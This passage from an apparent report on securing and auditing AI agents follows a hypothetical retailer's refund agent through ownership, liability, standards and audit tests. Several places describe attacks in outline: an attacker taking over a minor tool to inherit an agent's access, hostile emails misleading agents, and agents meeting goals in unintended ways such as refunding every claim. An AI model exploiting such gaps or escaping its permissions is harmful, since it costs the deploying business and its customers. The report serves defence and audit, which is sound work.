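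A single limit covering both refunds and credits would have stopped the loss. The complaint system could issue one allowance per complaint and deduct both from it. The retailer would still need to know when to review its controls again.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Upgraded model | All test cases, including cases for tools added since launch |
| New tool | What it can do together with the existing tools, and whether they share a limit |
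| More users | Their permissions and training, and the supervisor's workload |
| New company policy | Whether the instructions, limits and test cases still match it |
| New owner | Whether alerts reach them and they can stop the agent |

The fourth change is easy to miss because the agent itself stays the same. If the retailer extends its returns period from 30 to 60 days, an agent that was correct under the old policy will start refusing valid claims. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), includes the example of an agent that overlooks an extended returns policy.

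Some deployment businesses sell regular change as an advantage. OpenAI, for example, offers systems that improve with new models. A newer model may make fewer mistakes and resist prompt injection better, and a customer who freezes the old model would miss those gains. But the customer needs notice of each upgrade, time to test it, and a way to return to the earlier version if the results are worse.

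A full review of every change would bring back the delays that lead teams to work around the rules. The retailer could run its test cases automatically whenever anything changes, and reserve a full review for changes to what the agent can reach, how much it can spend or who can use it. The AWS report that Markovic describes recommends treating an agent's autonomy like "probation for a new hire", starting with human approval and keeping the option to tighten control again. The retailer could also put an upgraded model back on probation. For the first two weeks, a supervisor might have to approve every case in which it compensates a customer in more than one way.

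### Agents without an owner

The support manager's departure did more harm than any of the technical changes, because it removed the one check that covered both payment systems. The retailer's personnel department closed the manager's login and collected the laptop, but nobody asked which agents the manager was responsible for.

Keeping an owner for every agent gets harder as the number of agents grows. Atos, an IT services group that connects systems for other companies, operates 19,000 agents, according to Microsoft (2026), or about one for every three of the 56,000 employees to whom it has given Microsoft's office assistant. Atos manages the agents through a single system, and nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that any lack an owner. But if a company of that size lost the owners of a tenth of its agents each year, it would have to find new owners for about 1,900 agents, or more than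 seven every working day. In a survey by Gartner (2025), 75 per cent of IT application leaders said their organisations were piloting or deploying agents, or had already done so. Gartner named uncontrolled growth in the number of agents as one of the concerns holding back more autonomous ones.

An agent can also lose its owner without anyone leaving the company. For example, a department may merge with another, or a project's budget may end, while the agent keeps running under an account that the IT team maintains. If the agent issues refunds, the IT team can see that it is active but doesn't know whether the refunds are right. The support department can judge that but may not know where the agent's access tokens are.

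The owner therefore needs to understand the agent's work and have the authority to stop it. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) advises companies to find out how quickly they could stop an agent connected to their systems. At the retailer, a stop procedure that normally takes two minutes may take two days if the only person who can carry it out is on holiday. An easy fix is to name a deputy. Departing employees should also hand over their agents before they return their laptops, and the company should switch off any agent that nobody will take over.

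### Who answers for a fault

The CMA, a British regulator, tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or provided it. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a refund for a faulty kettle, the retailer can't send the customer to the consultancy. A business that breaks consumer law can face a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The law firm Cooley (2026) reads the guidance as placing legal responsibility on the business that deploys the agent rather than the model's developer.

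This is guidance on consumer law, not a ruling in a dispute between a retailer and its integrator. Data protection law adds further duties. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, holds organisations responsible for agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". An organisation's duties depend largely on whether it is a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the ICO expects these roles to be harder to settle when several companies supply parts of an agent. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for providers and deployers.

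Between the companies, who pays depends largely on the contract. The law firm Cripps concludes from the CMA's position that businesses need thorough testing and contractual protections when they buy an agent. A good contract might let the retailer recover its loss from the consultancy, but the retailer would still have to put things right with its customers first.

Each party can argue that another is responsible. The integrator can say that it delivered a working agent, the retailer accepted it, and the fault came from a tool added two months later. This is a fair defence for the double payments in October, but not for the token left under an engineer's login. The vendor can say that the customer controls the configuration, as Amazon did over the Kiro outage. Microsoft's *Manage user access and permissions for agents* likewise tells the customer's administrators to revisit and audit permissions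 regularly. The vendor's argument is reasonable for settings the customer can see, but much less so when the vendor upgrades the model without notice.

Companies have mostly settled such questions for ordinary cloud services, according to SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller. They are harder to settle for agents, partly because the customer had no say in how the developer trained the model.

At the retailer, the support manager should answer for what the agent does each day, and the security team for the limits it promised to enforce. The CMA wants someone "with appropriate experience" to review an agent's refund decisions regularly, which suggests someone in the support department. The business owner may argue that the security team approved the agent, but that team can't be expected to know that a customer can't get both a refund and store credit, even though it can check whether a token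 grants too much access.

That division works only if the contracts support it. The retailer's contract with the consultancy should set a date for removing the engineers' access, a period of free fault repairs and phone support on Saturdays. Its contract with the vendor should require notice before a model changes and access to the logs after a fault. Without the logs, the retailer might not be able to show whether the October payments came from the new model or from its own store-credit tool.

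## What standards and laws require

The retailer's contracts can specify who has to revoke a token, but they can't show whether its controls are good enough. To judge that, a company will usually look for a published standard or a law. The main candidates are joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in five countries, a risk list from the software-security foundation OWASP, work in progress at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, a framework from Singapore's government, and the EU's AI Act.

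| Instrument | Does it bind companies? | Whom it addresses | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-country guidance | No | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | The few practices that are specific enough to test |
| OWASP list | No | People who build, defend or buy agents | Whether a company has considered each risk |
| NIST's work on agents | No | US agencies and companies | Very little until NIST finishes it |
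| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if they adopt it or a contract requires it | Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI | Whether the company has a working management process |
| Singapore's framework | No | Organisations that deploy agents | Whether the recommended limits and checkpoints exist |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but its main duties cover only high-risk uses and start in December 2027 | Providers and deployers | Documents and logs, which authorities can demand |

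### The five-country guidance

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It sorts the risks of agents into five groups. The table gives examples of these risks for the refund agent.

| Risk group | What can go wrong | Example |
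|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has too much access, or someone steals its identity | A thief uses the agent's payment token |
| Design and configuration | Nobody vets a component, or permission checks run only at startup | The agent keeps access that the retailer has withdrawn |
| Behaviour | The agent meets its goal in a way nobody intended | It closes complaints quickly by refunding every claim |
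| Structural | An error spreads between connected agents and tools | A stock agent wrongly reports a recall, and the refund agent pays every owner who writes in |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace an outcome to its cause | Three agents handled a refund, and their logs don't match |

One failure can belong to several groups. In the agencies' procurement scenario, mentioned earlier, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's access. The agencies classify this scenario under privilege, but the other agents' trust is also a structural weakness, and the misleadingly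 normal logs are an accountability problem.

The attacker in this scenario needed only the least important tool, and didn't have to break into the finance system, because the agent kept all its access while using that tool. A company that vets only its sensitive connections would miss this weakness.

Some of the agencies' recommendations are specific enough to test. One is that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs a person's approval. The retailer meets this recommendation if its payment system holds every refund above $200 for approval, but not if the prompt lets the model decide which refunds are unusual.

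The agencies also want a central service to check identity and permission at every request. In another of their scenarios, an agent that sorts support tickets uses a scheduling component from an outside supplier. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions. The attacker reaches account management and, from there, the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permission again at each request could have blocked the attacker, but it would also delay each request slightly, and the agent would have to stop whenever the central service failed.

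Two further rules are that an agent should have no write access to logs and should not be able to change its own privileges. If it passes authority to another agent without specific approval, the grant needs an expiry time and a record of who gave it. An auditor could check each of these requirements on a test system in an afternoon.

The recommendation that agents stop and escalate when uncertain is much harder to test. The agencies warn that language models often fail to recognise the limits of their knowledge, so an agent may continue when it should stop. The retailer would do better to define uncertainty by conditions that ordinary software can check, such as a missing order number or a claim for an item the customer never bought.

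#### A long list without pass marks

The chapters on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents contain 108 recommended practices.

| Chapter | Practices |
|---|---|
| Designing | 14 |
| Developing | 34 |
| Deploying | 23 |
| Operating | 37 |

The agencies don't rank their recommendations, so one to improve staff's AI literacy has the same status as one to stop agents from taking high-impact actions without approval. If the retailer spent half a day on each of the 60 practices for deployment and operation, one agent would take 30 working days. Some of that work would apply to all 12 of its agents, but a small security team would still have to choose where to begin.

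Few of the practices set a measurable threshold either. The agencies recommend "robust" input validation and "regular" security assessments, words that could describe almost any effort. This vagueness is reasonable in part, because the agencies are writing for defence ministries as well as retailers, and a threshold that suits one would be wrong for the other. But they could have picked ten practices to do first without fixing any numbers. A company can now adopt only the easier half of the practices and truthfully report that it has drawn on the guidance.

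The agencies label each chapter for developers, vendors or operators. A consultancy that connects another company's agent to a customer's systems could be a vendor or an operator, or could decide that it is neither. In a disclaimer, the agencies describe the material as general and accept no responsibility for losses. A customer can still make individual practices binding on the consultancy by writing them into the contract, however the consultancy classifies itself.

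#### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies' broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. But in the same introduction, they note that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. Later they explain how to control high-stakes actions by requiring a person's approval as well as agreement among several agents, though organisations that followed the broadest advice would not need these controls. In practice, most companies in the Illumio survey had already dropped human approval for some actions.

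The advice is more convincing as a rule about where to start. In their conclusion, the agencies recommend introducing agents gradually, beginning with low-risk tasks, and assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices and standards mature. The agencies don't define "low-risk", and on a strict reading the refund agent's work would not qualify because it involves money and home addresses.

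Elsewhere the agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is better than classifying the whole agent. This fits the approval tiers described earlier, which separate reading an order from changing the refund limits. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent. If the retailer refunds every item under $20 without question, a rule in the order system can issue those refunds without a model that a hostile email could mislead.

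### The OWASP list

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, developed with more than 100 experts, on 9 December 2025. Two entries bear on an integrator's choice of tools and permissions. "Tool misuse and exploitation" covers an agent's harmful use of legitimate tools, for instance because the instructions were ambiguous, someone manipulated a tool's output, or individually safe steps were unsafe in combination. Microsoft summarizes "identity and privilege abuse" as exploiting inherited credentials, delegated trust or chains of roles. According to Auth0, which sells login software, this entry also includes confused deputies, credentials that persist between sessions, and permissions that change between the check and the action.

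Fixing one of these problems can leave the other in place. Auth0 describes an agent that needs to look up a finance executive's meetings for the day. Its only tool is a calendar, but the tool signs in with a token for the executive's entire Google account. A reviewer who read only the list of tools would miss this and approve the agent. The refund agent has the reverse problem. Its token is limited to one order, but the agent still pays a false claim on that order.

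The usual remedies for the two problems differ. Aikido, a security vendor, lists checks on the inputs to each tool call for the first problem, and short-lived credentials and a separate identity for each agent for the second. The PocketOS deletion involved both problems, with a genuine delete function and an overly broad token.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that launched the list, presents the entries as a response to incidents. It cites Amazon Q as an example of tool misuse but gives no incident counts, so a company can't use the post to decide which risk to spend money on first. The list is most useful as a shared vocabulary. If a penetration tester and an integrator both call a finding "identity and privilege abuse", they are less likely to argue about whether it is a prompt problem.

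### NIST's unfinished work

NIST's cybersecurity centre is trying to apply existing identity standards to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed this in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and invited comments on open questions. These included how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. The second question is a problem for the overlap rule, because a clerk may have permission to see each piece of data but not the combined answer.

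The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In November, Galluzzo, one of the paper's four authors, still described the demonstration project as planned. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". The project is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. Its first phase will exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it won't help the retailer if customers start sending their own agents to ask for refunds.

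NIST has published more practical advice. In August, *Back to the Future* criticised five habits: giving agents people's passwords, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under a local user's account, and relying too heavily on human approval. It compares the last of these to attacks in which a criminal sends login prompts until the victim accepts one. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in the same series in October.

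The August post also points to standards that could fill the gap Surapani and colleagues found, where neither MCP nor Bedrock could represent the task. Rich Authorization Requests let a program ask for permission to do something specific instead of for a broad scope. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the details of a permission along a chain of calls, so that each step can narrow it. An integrator can use either standard only if the systems at both ends support it.

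In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes their recommendations to agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. The August post also recommends tying a token to a secret key that the sender must prove it holds, so that a thief with only the token could not use it. This might not have protected Drift's customers, because the attackers had reached the cloud environment that held the tokens and could have taken any keys stored with them.

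NIST's control overlays may eventually be more useful to an auditor. US federal agencies must follow NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and many companies adopt it voluntarily. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a full set of those controls adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST plans one overlay for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. So far it has published only an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026.

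The project has a new name, however. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* reports that an executive order of 29 September requires federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Companies should search for the agent overlays under both names. The change does not affect what the controls will require.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's framework

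ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI across an organisation. A company that adopts it must set policies, assign roles, assess risks and review its own performance. An annex lists 38 controls, none of them specific to agents, and the company can leave out any control if it justifies the decision.

Two of the controls are relevant to the integrator's work. One calls for the company to decide when a system must log events, at a minimum whenever it is in use. The other calls for the company to divide responsibilities among itself, its suppliers and its customers. The retailer's contracts with its consultancy and vendor could help meet this second control.

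An independent body can certify a company against the standard, so this is the only voluntary document of the five with an established outside check. But the certificate covers the management process, and a company with a sound process can still approve a bad setting. The retailer could have had documented roles, a risk register and annual reviews while its refund agent held a token for all 50,000 orders.

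Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Its four parts cover limiting risks in advance, keeping people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but it addresses an integrator's daily work much more directly than the ISO standard does. Its recommendations include an identity for each agent, limits on tools, approval checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

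The Singaporean authority also recommends that companies check after launch whether human oversight still works. This is valuable because the testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely refused a dangerous command after 50 prompts. The authority does not set a minimum catch rate, so each company has to decide when its reviewers have become too tired to count as a control.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems, a term broad enough to include agents, and has no separate category for them. Most of its duties depend on what a system is for. High-risk uses include those on a list that covers recruitment, the evaluation of workers, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure. AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or is itself such a product.

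An agent that refunds kettles is in neither group. An agent that screens job applicants is normally high-risk, although the Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks if they don't involve profiling people. The Act classifies agents by their purpose, not their access, so the high-risk duties may not apply to a coding agent that can delete a car-rental company's live database, even though they normally apply to a CV-screening agent that can't delete anything.

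A lighter duty applies more widely: providers must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty covers the refund agent if it answers customers without a clerk in between.

#### Logging and oversight

The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

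| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Builds the system to record events automatically; keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Gives the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Operation | Supplies instructions for use | Follows them, monitors the system, and suspends use and tells the provider if a serious risk appears |

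Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. Authorities can demand the technical documents and the logs, but most providers of systems on the list assess their own compliance before launch.

The Act's logging requirement is less detailed than the kettle refund entry described earlier. Logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most uses the Act doesn't list fields to record, such as the token or the approver. The people overseeing the system must be able to override it and to recognise their own tendency to trust it too much. The Act doesn't generally require them to approve each action, and it doesn't say how many errors they have to catch.

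#### When an integrator becomes the provider

A consultancy may assume that the provider is always the company that sold the software. Under the Act, a deployer or any other third party takes over the provider's duties if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects its compliance or its purpose
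- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these, changing a system's purpose, is the easiest to do by accident. The refund agent's log already contains a detailed record of each clerk's working day. Suppose the support manager asks the consultancy to add a tool that uses this record to score how clerks handle complaints. Evaluating workers is on the high-risk list, so the customer-service agent becomes a high-risk system, and whoever changed its purpose becomes its provider. The original vendor must then cooperate and supply technical information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

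The consultancy wrote the code and the retailer asked for it, so it may be hard to tell which of them made the change. Similarly, a company that commissions a custom-built, high-risk agent and puts it into service under its own name can be both the provider and the deployer, even if it employs no programmers. The contract should therefore name the provider before work begins, although its label won't protect a party that meets the legal definition of a provider.

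#### The postponement

High-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Commission had argued for more time mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. This is a fair reason, because a duty to log "events" is hard to meet or enforce until it is clear which events count. But the delay also means that a company can launch a recruitment agent today and run it for a year before the logging and oversight duties begin.

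Some agents may stay exempt for longer, because a system in service before its compliance date comes under the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly. An ordinary program could run unchanged for years and remain exempt, but agents seldom stay the same for long. A new model or tool could end the exemption, depending on how strictly authorities read "significantly". A company that wants to rely on the exemption needs a record of every change since launch.

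### The integrator's decisions compared

The documents agree most about logs and least about approval. The five-country guidance adds checkpoints, while NIST warns against using too many. In the table, "company decides" means the standard requires a process for managing risk but lets the company choose the setting.

| Instrument | Identity | Tools | Approval | Logs | Stopping the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
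| Five-country guidance | A separate, verifiable identity for each agent | Approved tools and versions only | People set the rules; high-impact actions wait for a person | All actions, where the agent can't write to the log | Interruption during a task, and a way to roll back |
| OWASP list | Separate identities and short-lived credentials | Narrow permissions and a check on every call | A warning about explanations that mislead the approver | No entry of its own | No entry of its own |
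| NIST's work on agents | A unique identity tied to the user or system behind it | Narrow access that fits the task | Sparing use, to avoid fatigue | Still asking how to make them tamper-proof | Short-lived credentials and token revocation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides | Required at least while the system is in use | Company decides |
| Singapore's framework | An identity for each agent | Limits set before launch | Checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Logging and monitoring after launch | A way to take the agent offline |
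| EU AI Act (high-risk uses) | No specific rule | Use that follows the provider's instructions | Trained people who can override the system | Automatic, kept for at least six months | A stop button or similar procedure |

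## Audits and tests before and after launch

A company can meet many of these requirements with documentation alone. How much an audit adds depends on whether the auditor checks that a policy exists, that the setting that enforces it is in place, or that the control works when tested. Even with a sound policy and the right setting, the refund agent can still pay a refund it should hold.

| Question | What the auditor examines | Result |
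|---|---|---|
| Is there a policy? | The written refund rules | Pass: a supervisor must approve refunds above $200 |
| Is the setting in place? | The approval rule in the payment system | Pass: the rule is on, with a threshold of $200 |
| Does the control work when tried? | A $201 refund that nobody approves | Fail: the system holds it for an hour, then pays it |

In this example, the integrator set the right threshold but left the payment system set to treat an unanswered request as approved. An auditor who read the policy and checked the threshold would find nothing wrong. A trial would expose the fault within about an hour if the tester waited for the request to expire.

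### A practical audit of the refund agent

The retailer needs a test copy of the agent with the same model, instructions, tools, roles and approval rules, but with invented customers and a payment connection that can't pay out. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to an international financial watchdog in July 2026, points out that testing the model alone can't establish whether a company has properly controlled the agent it runs. AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a startup that certifies and insures agents.

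| Step | Evidence it should leave | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List effective permissions and compare them with use | A dated export from every system that issued a token, with the last use of each permission | A permission with no recent use and no recorded reason |
| 2. Attempt a forbidden action in the test copy | The request, the refusal and the unchanged record | The action runs, or the refusal leaves no log entry |
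| 3. Request a refund that nobody approves | The held request, and a payment record that shows no payment | Money moves, either at once or when the request expires |
| 4. Reconstruct a random past refund from logs alone | A timeline with any gaps marked | The auditor has to ask someone what happened |
| 5. Revoke a token and time how long access lasts | The time of revocation and of the last successful call | Access outlasts a limit set before the test |

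The permission list should come from the systems that issued the tokens, because the agent platform's list of tools can leave out access the agent gains through other software, as with the code interpreters in Amazon's AgentCore.

To test a forbidden action, the tester should ask the agent to do it and also send the call directly with the agent's token. If the tester only asks and the agent declines, the test shows that the model refused once, but the token may still allow the action. Suitable attempts include reading an order unrelated to the complaint and changing a delivery address. The tester should then check the order itself, because an error message doesn't prove that nothing changed.

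The approval test also has to show that a legitimate refund can get through, because otherwise a payment system that blocks every refund would pass the test. After the system holds the $201 refund, the tester approves it and checks that exactly $201 would go out, and only once. The tester should also try to evade the limit by splitting a $300 refund into two of $150.

For the reconstruction, the auditor picks a refund at random from the payment company's statement. Picking from the agent's own log would exclude any refund missing from it. Someone who didn't build the agent then works out who requested and approved the refund, what the agent read and which permission it used. The auditor checks the answer with the clerk only afterwards.

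#### Timing a revocation

In the revocation drill, a small program uses the agent's token to read a test order every five seconds. An employee revokes the token, and the program keeps trying until the order system refuses. Some systems check a token's signature and expiry time without checking with the issuer that it is still valid, so a revoked token works until it expires. If the token expires an hour after it is revoked, an agent that takes 2,000 actions in a ten-hour day could take another 200 in that time.

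The retailer should repeat the drill for the mail, order and payment tokens, and check that the agent can't use a refresh token to get a new access token. The measured time should include finding someone who is allowed to revoke the token. AIUC wants companies to test whether staff can pause an agent or revoke its access, but it sets no time limit. The retailer could set a limit of five minutes, and should write it down before the drill so that nobody adjusts it to fit the result.

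### Narrowing a role from its record of use

A company can partly automate the comparison between the permissions an agent has and those it uses. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* describes IAM Access Analyzer, which reads the log of a role's activity and drafts a policy from it. The integrator also sets a ceiling that the role can't exceed even if someone later widens its policy. The agent works with temporary credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes, and someone repeats the analysis every quarter to find access the agent no longer uses.

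Suppose the refund agent has 14 permissions and used six in the past 90 days. A policy based on that usage would remove the other eight. Seven of those, such as permission to cancel subscriptions, may no longer be needed. The eighth lets the agent refund orders more than a year old, which it needs to do only when a manufacturer recalls a product.

If recalls happen once a year on average and at random times, there is a 78 per cent chance that 90 days of logs contain none. For a full year of logs, the chance is still 37 per cent. The retailer would discover the missing permission during a recall, with hundreds of customers waiting, and an administrator in a hurry might grant far too much access. The AWS guidance doesn't discuss rare but necessary actions, but it does warn against widening permissions after an error without checking whether the request was legitimate, because companies tend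 to leave such grants in place permanently.

The support manager should therefore review the unused permissions before anyone removes them. A permission for a rare task can be kept out of the agent's daily role and granted on request. AWS recommends giving this kind of temporary access for elevated permissions and removing it automatically when the operation ends. The retailer can rehearse a recall in the test copy once a year to check that the request still works.

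Usage data also doesn't show whether the agent needed everything it read. If the agent has been reading 300 orders to answer each complaint, the analysis will treat all 300 reads as normal. Somebody who knows the work has to judge how many of those reads were necessary.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the retailer gives the agent 300 test complaints and it handles every one correctly. The agent may still fail fairly often. As with the random checks of refunds, a failure rate of p gives a (1 − p)^n chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

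p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1 per cent, so the result is compatible with 100 failures in 10,000 actions.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
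| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But the earlier estimate of reviewer overload assumed that 0.1 per cent of actions were bad, and the retailer would need about 3,000 trials with no bad actions to show that its agent does no worse than that. Even if the retailer successfully reconstructed ten past refunds, the logs could still be inadequate for a quarter of all refunds.

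Published test counts are easy to overrate for the same reason. KPMG (2026) announced that one of its agent platforms had undergone more than 900 technical tests for a certificate. If all 900 had looked for the same kind of failure and found none, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.3 per cent. But the tests covered several subjects, including hallucinations, content safety and prompt injection. If 150 of them tested for prompt injection and found no failures, the upper bound for prompt injection would be 2 per cent.

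The formula suits the model's behaviour better than it suits enforced limits. If the payment system holds a $201 refund once, it will probably hold 300 identical requests, so repeating the test adds little. The tester learns more by varying the case, for example with a refund of exactly $200, a refund in another currency or a second refund on the same order.

#### When the bound does not hold

The bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's future work. Replacing the model breaks this assumption, because the 300 trials tested an agent the retailer no longer runs. Changing the instructions or tools can do the same. If the agent fails a test and someone fixes the fault, rerunning the same 300 complaints shows only that the agent now passes those 300. The retailer needs new complaints to estimate how the agent will do on others.

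Tests that leave out unusual inputs can miss the failures those inputs cause. Suppose 2 per cent of complaints concern gifts, where the complainant isn't the person who paid, and the agent gets half of these wrong. Its overall failure rate is 1 per cent, but 300 tests without any gifts would find none of these failures. Drawing test cases at random from real complaints helps, though the retailer would expect only about six gift complaints in 300 cases.

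Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so the retailer's average failure rate is a poor measure of the risk they pose. If one in 1,000 variations of a hostile email gets past the agent, an attacker who sends 1,000 variations has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and can then reuse the one that worked. Tests by people trying to defeat the agent are more useful than this average, and so are limits that hold even after an attack on the model succeeds.

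Checks after launch have the advantage of using real complaints. Each week's random sample of refunds adds to the number of trials. As long as the samples contain no errors and the agent stays the same, the upper bound on its error rate falls. The count restarts from zero when the vendor replaces the model.

### CAGE-1

Some evaluators have tried to turn such tests into a score. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding whether a company's agent is ready for use. An assessor rates the agent from 0 to 4 on each of 12 dimensions, including authority, policy enforcement, memory, tool safety, human oversight, behaviour after a failure and value to the business. The table applies the ratings to the retailer's $200 limit.

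| Level | Meaning | The $200 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0, uncontrolled | Nobody manages the behaviour | The agent can refund any amount |
| 1, manual | The control depends on a person | Clerks look out for large refunds |
| 2, defined | The company has documented the rule but not consistently automated it | The refund policy states the limit |
| 3, enforced | Software applies the rule when the agent acts | The payment system holds larger refunds |
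| 4, assured | The company also monitors the control, keeps evidence and can replay a decision | An auditor can repeat a held refund and get the same result |

Before launch, an agent should reach level 3 or 4 on every high-risk dimension. This rule is useful because it stops a company from offsetting weak tool safety with a high score for business value. Sure gives the example of an agent that can initiate refunds, which needs more evidence than one that summarises public help pages.

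Sure's main test is whether a company can prove that it met all the conditions for an action before the action took effect. In one scenario, an employee asks an agent to pay a supplier $75,000. The employee may create payments but can't approve any above $50,000. The agent should prepare the payment without sending it, and the system should record which condition failed. When the assessor adds the approval and repeats the request, the payment should go through.

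The framework has not had a real test. Sure proposes a trial on three to five agents but doesn't report one. In the payment example, six dimensions rise to level 4 once the controls are in place, but Sure describes the scenarios as illustrative, so these scores are not measurements. The table of scores has a column headed "Observed difference", which could mislead a reader who skips the introduction.

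CAGE-1 also doesn't specify how many trials a rating requires, how to combine the 12 ratings into a decision, or how closely two assessors should agree. A company could give itself level 4 after replaying one refund, although a single clean trial is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. Sure acknowledges that the framework isn't a certification and can't fix bad identity data or unclear policies. It works best as a list of things to test, with the retailer setting the number of trials and the pass mark.

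### Certificates and who pays for them

Customers often ask for an outsider's opinion instead of a company's own score. SOC 2, the most familiar certificate or report in the table, is an accountant's report on a service provider's controls.

| Check | What it covers | Who pays | When the next check comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | A provider's general controls over customer data | The provider | Usually after a year |
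| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A company's process for managing AI | The company | Every year, with renewal after three years |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The controls and tested behaviour of a particular agent | The company seeking the certificate | Tests every three months and a new audit each year |
| Insurance application | Mostly governance, human review and records | The applicant, through the premium | Usually at renewal |

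SOC reports can give a provider's customers assurance that its controls are "suitably designed and operating effectively", according to Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. But these controls are general ones, such as who can log in to a server. An agent vendor could have a clean SOC 2 report even if nobody has tried to make its agent pay a false claim. That may change, since the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) is revising the criteria, and KPMG expects the new version to cover AI.

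The ISO audit has two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Auditors first review the management system's documents and design, then check how well it operates. They can complete both stages without testing the refund agent.

In each of these schemes, the auditor works for the company it examines. For ISO/IEC 42001, the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from India's accreditation board, NABCB, requires a legally enforceable agreement between the certifier and its client and leaves the certifier responsible for the certification decision. Rules like this give some protection, but auditors still want to keep their clients, and the people who rely on the certificate usually have no say in choosing the auditor.

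Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* describes software vendors that refer clients to accounting firms and promise quick, cheap reports, which may pressure the firms into superficial checks. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (March 2026) covered an anonymous whistleblower's claim that Delve, a compliance startup, had fabricated evidence and sent customers to firms that approved reports without proper scrutiny. Delve denies this and says independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. A customer who doubts a report can ask the vendor to repeat one of the tests while the customer watches.

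#### AIUC-1

An audit under the AIUC-1 standard comes closest to the practical audit described above. Auditors review an agent's live code, configuration and logs before the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that performs these audits. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, which reproduces part of the standard, lists outside tests of tool calls as mandatory at least every three months. These tests check whether the agent takes unauthorised actions or reaches restricted information.

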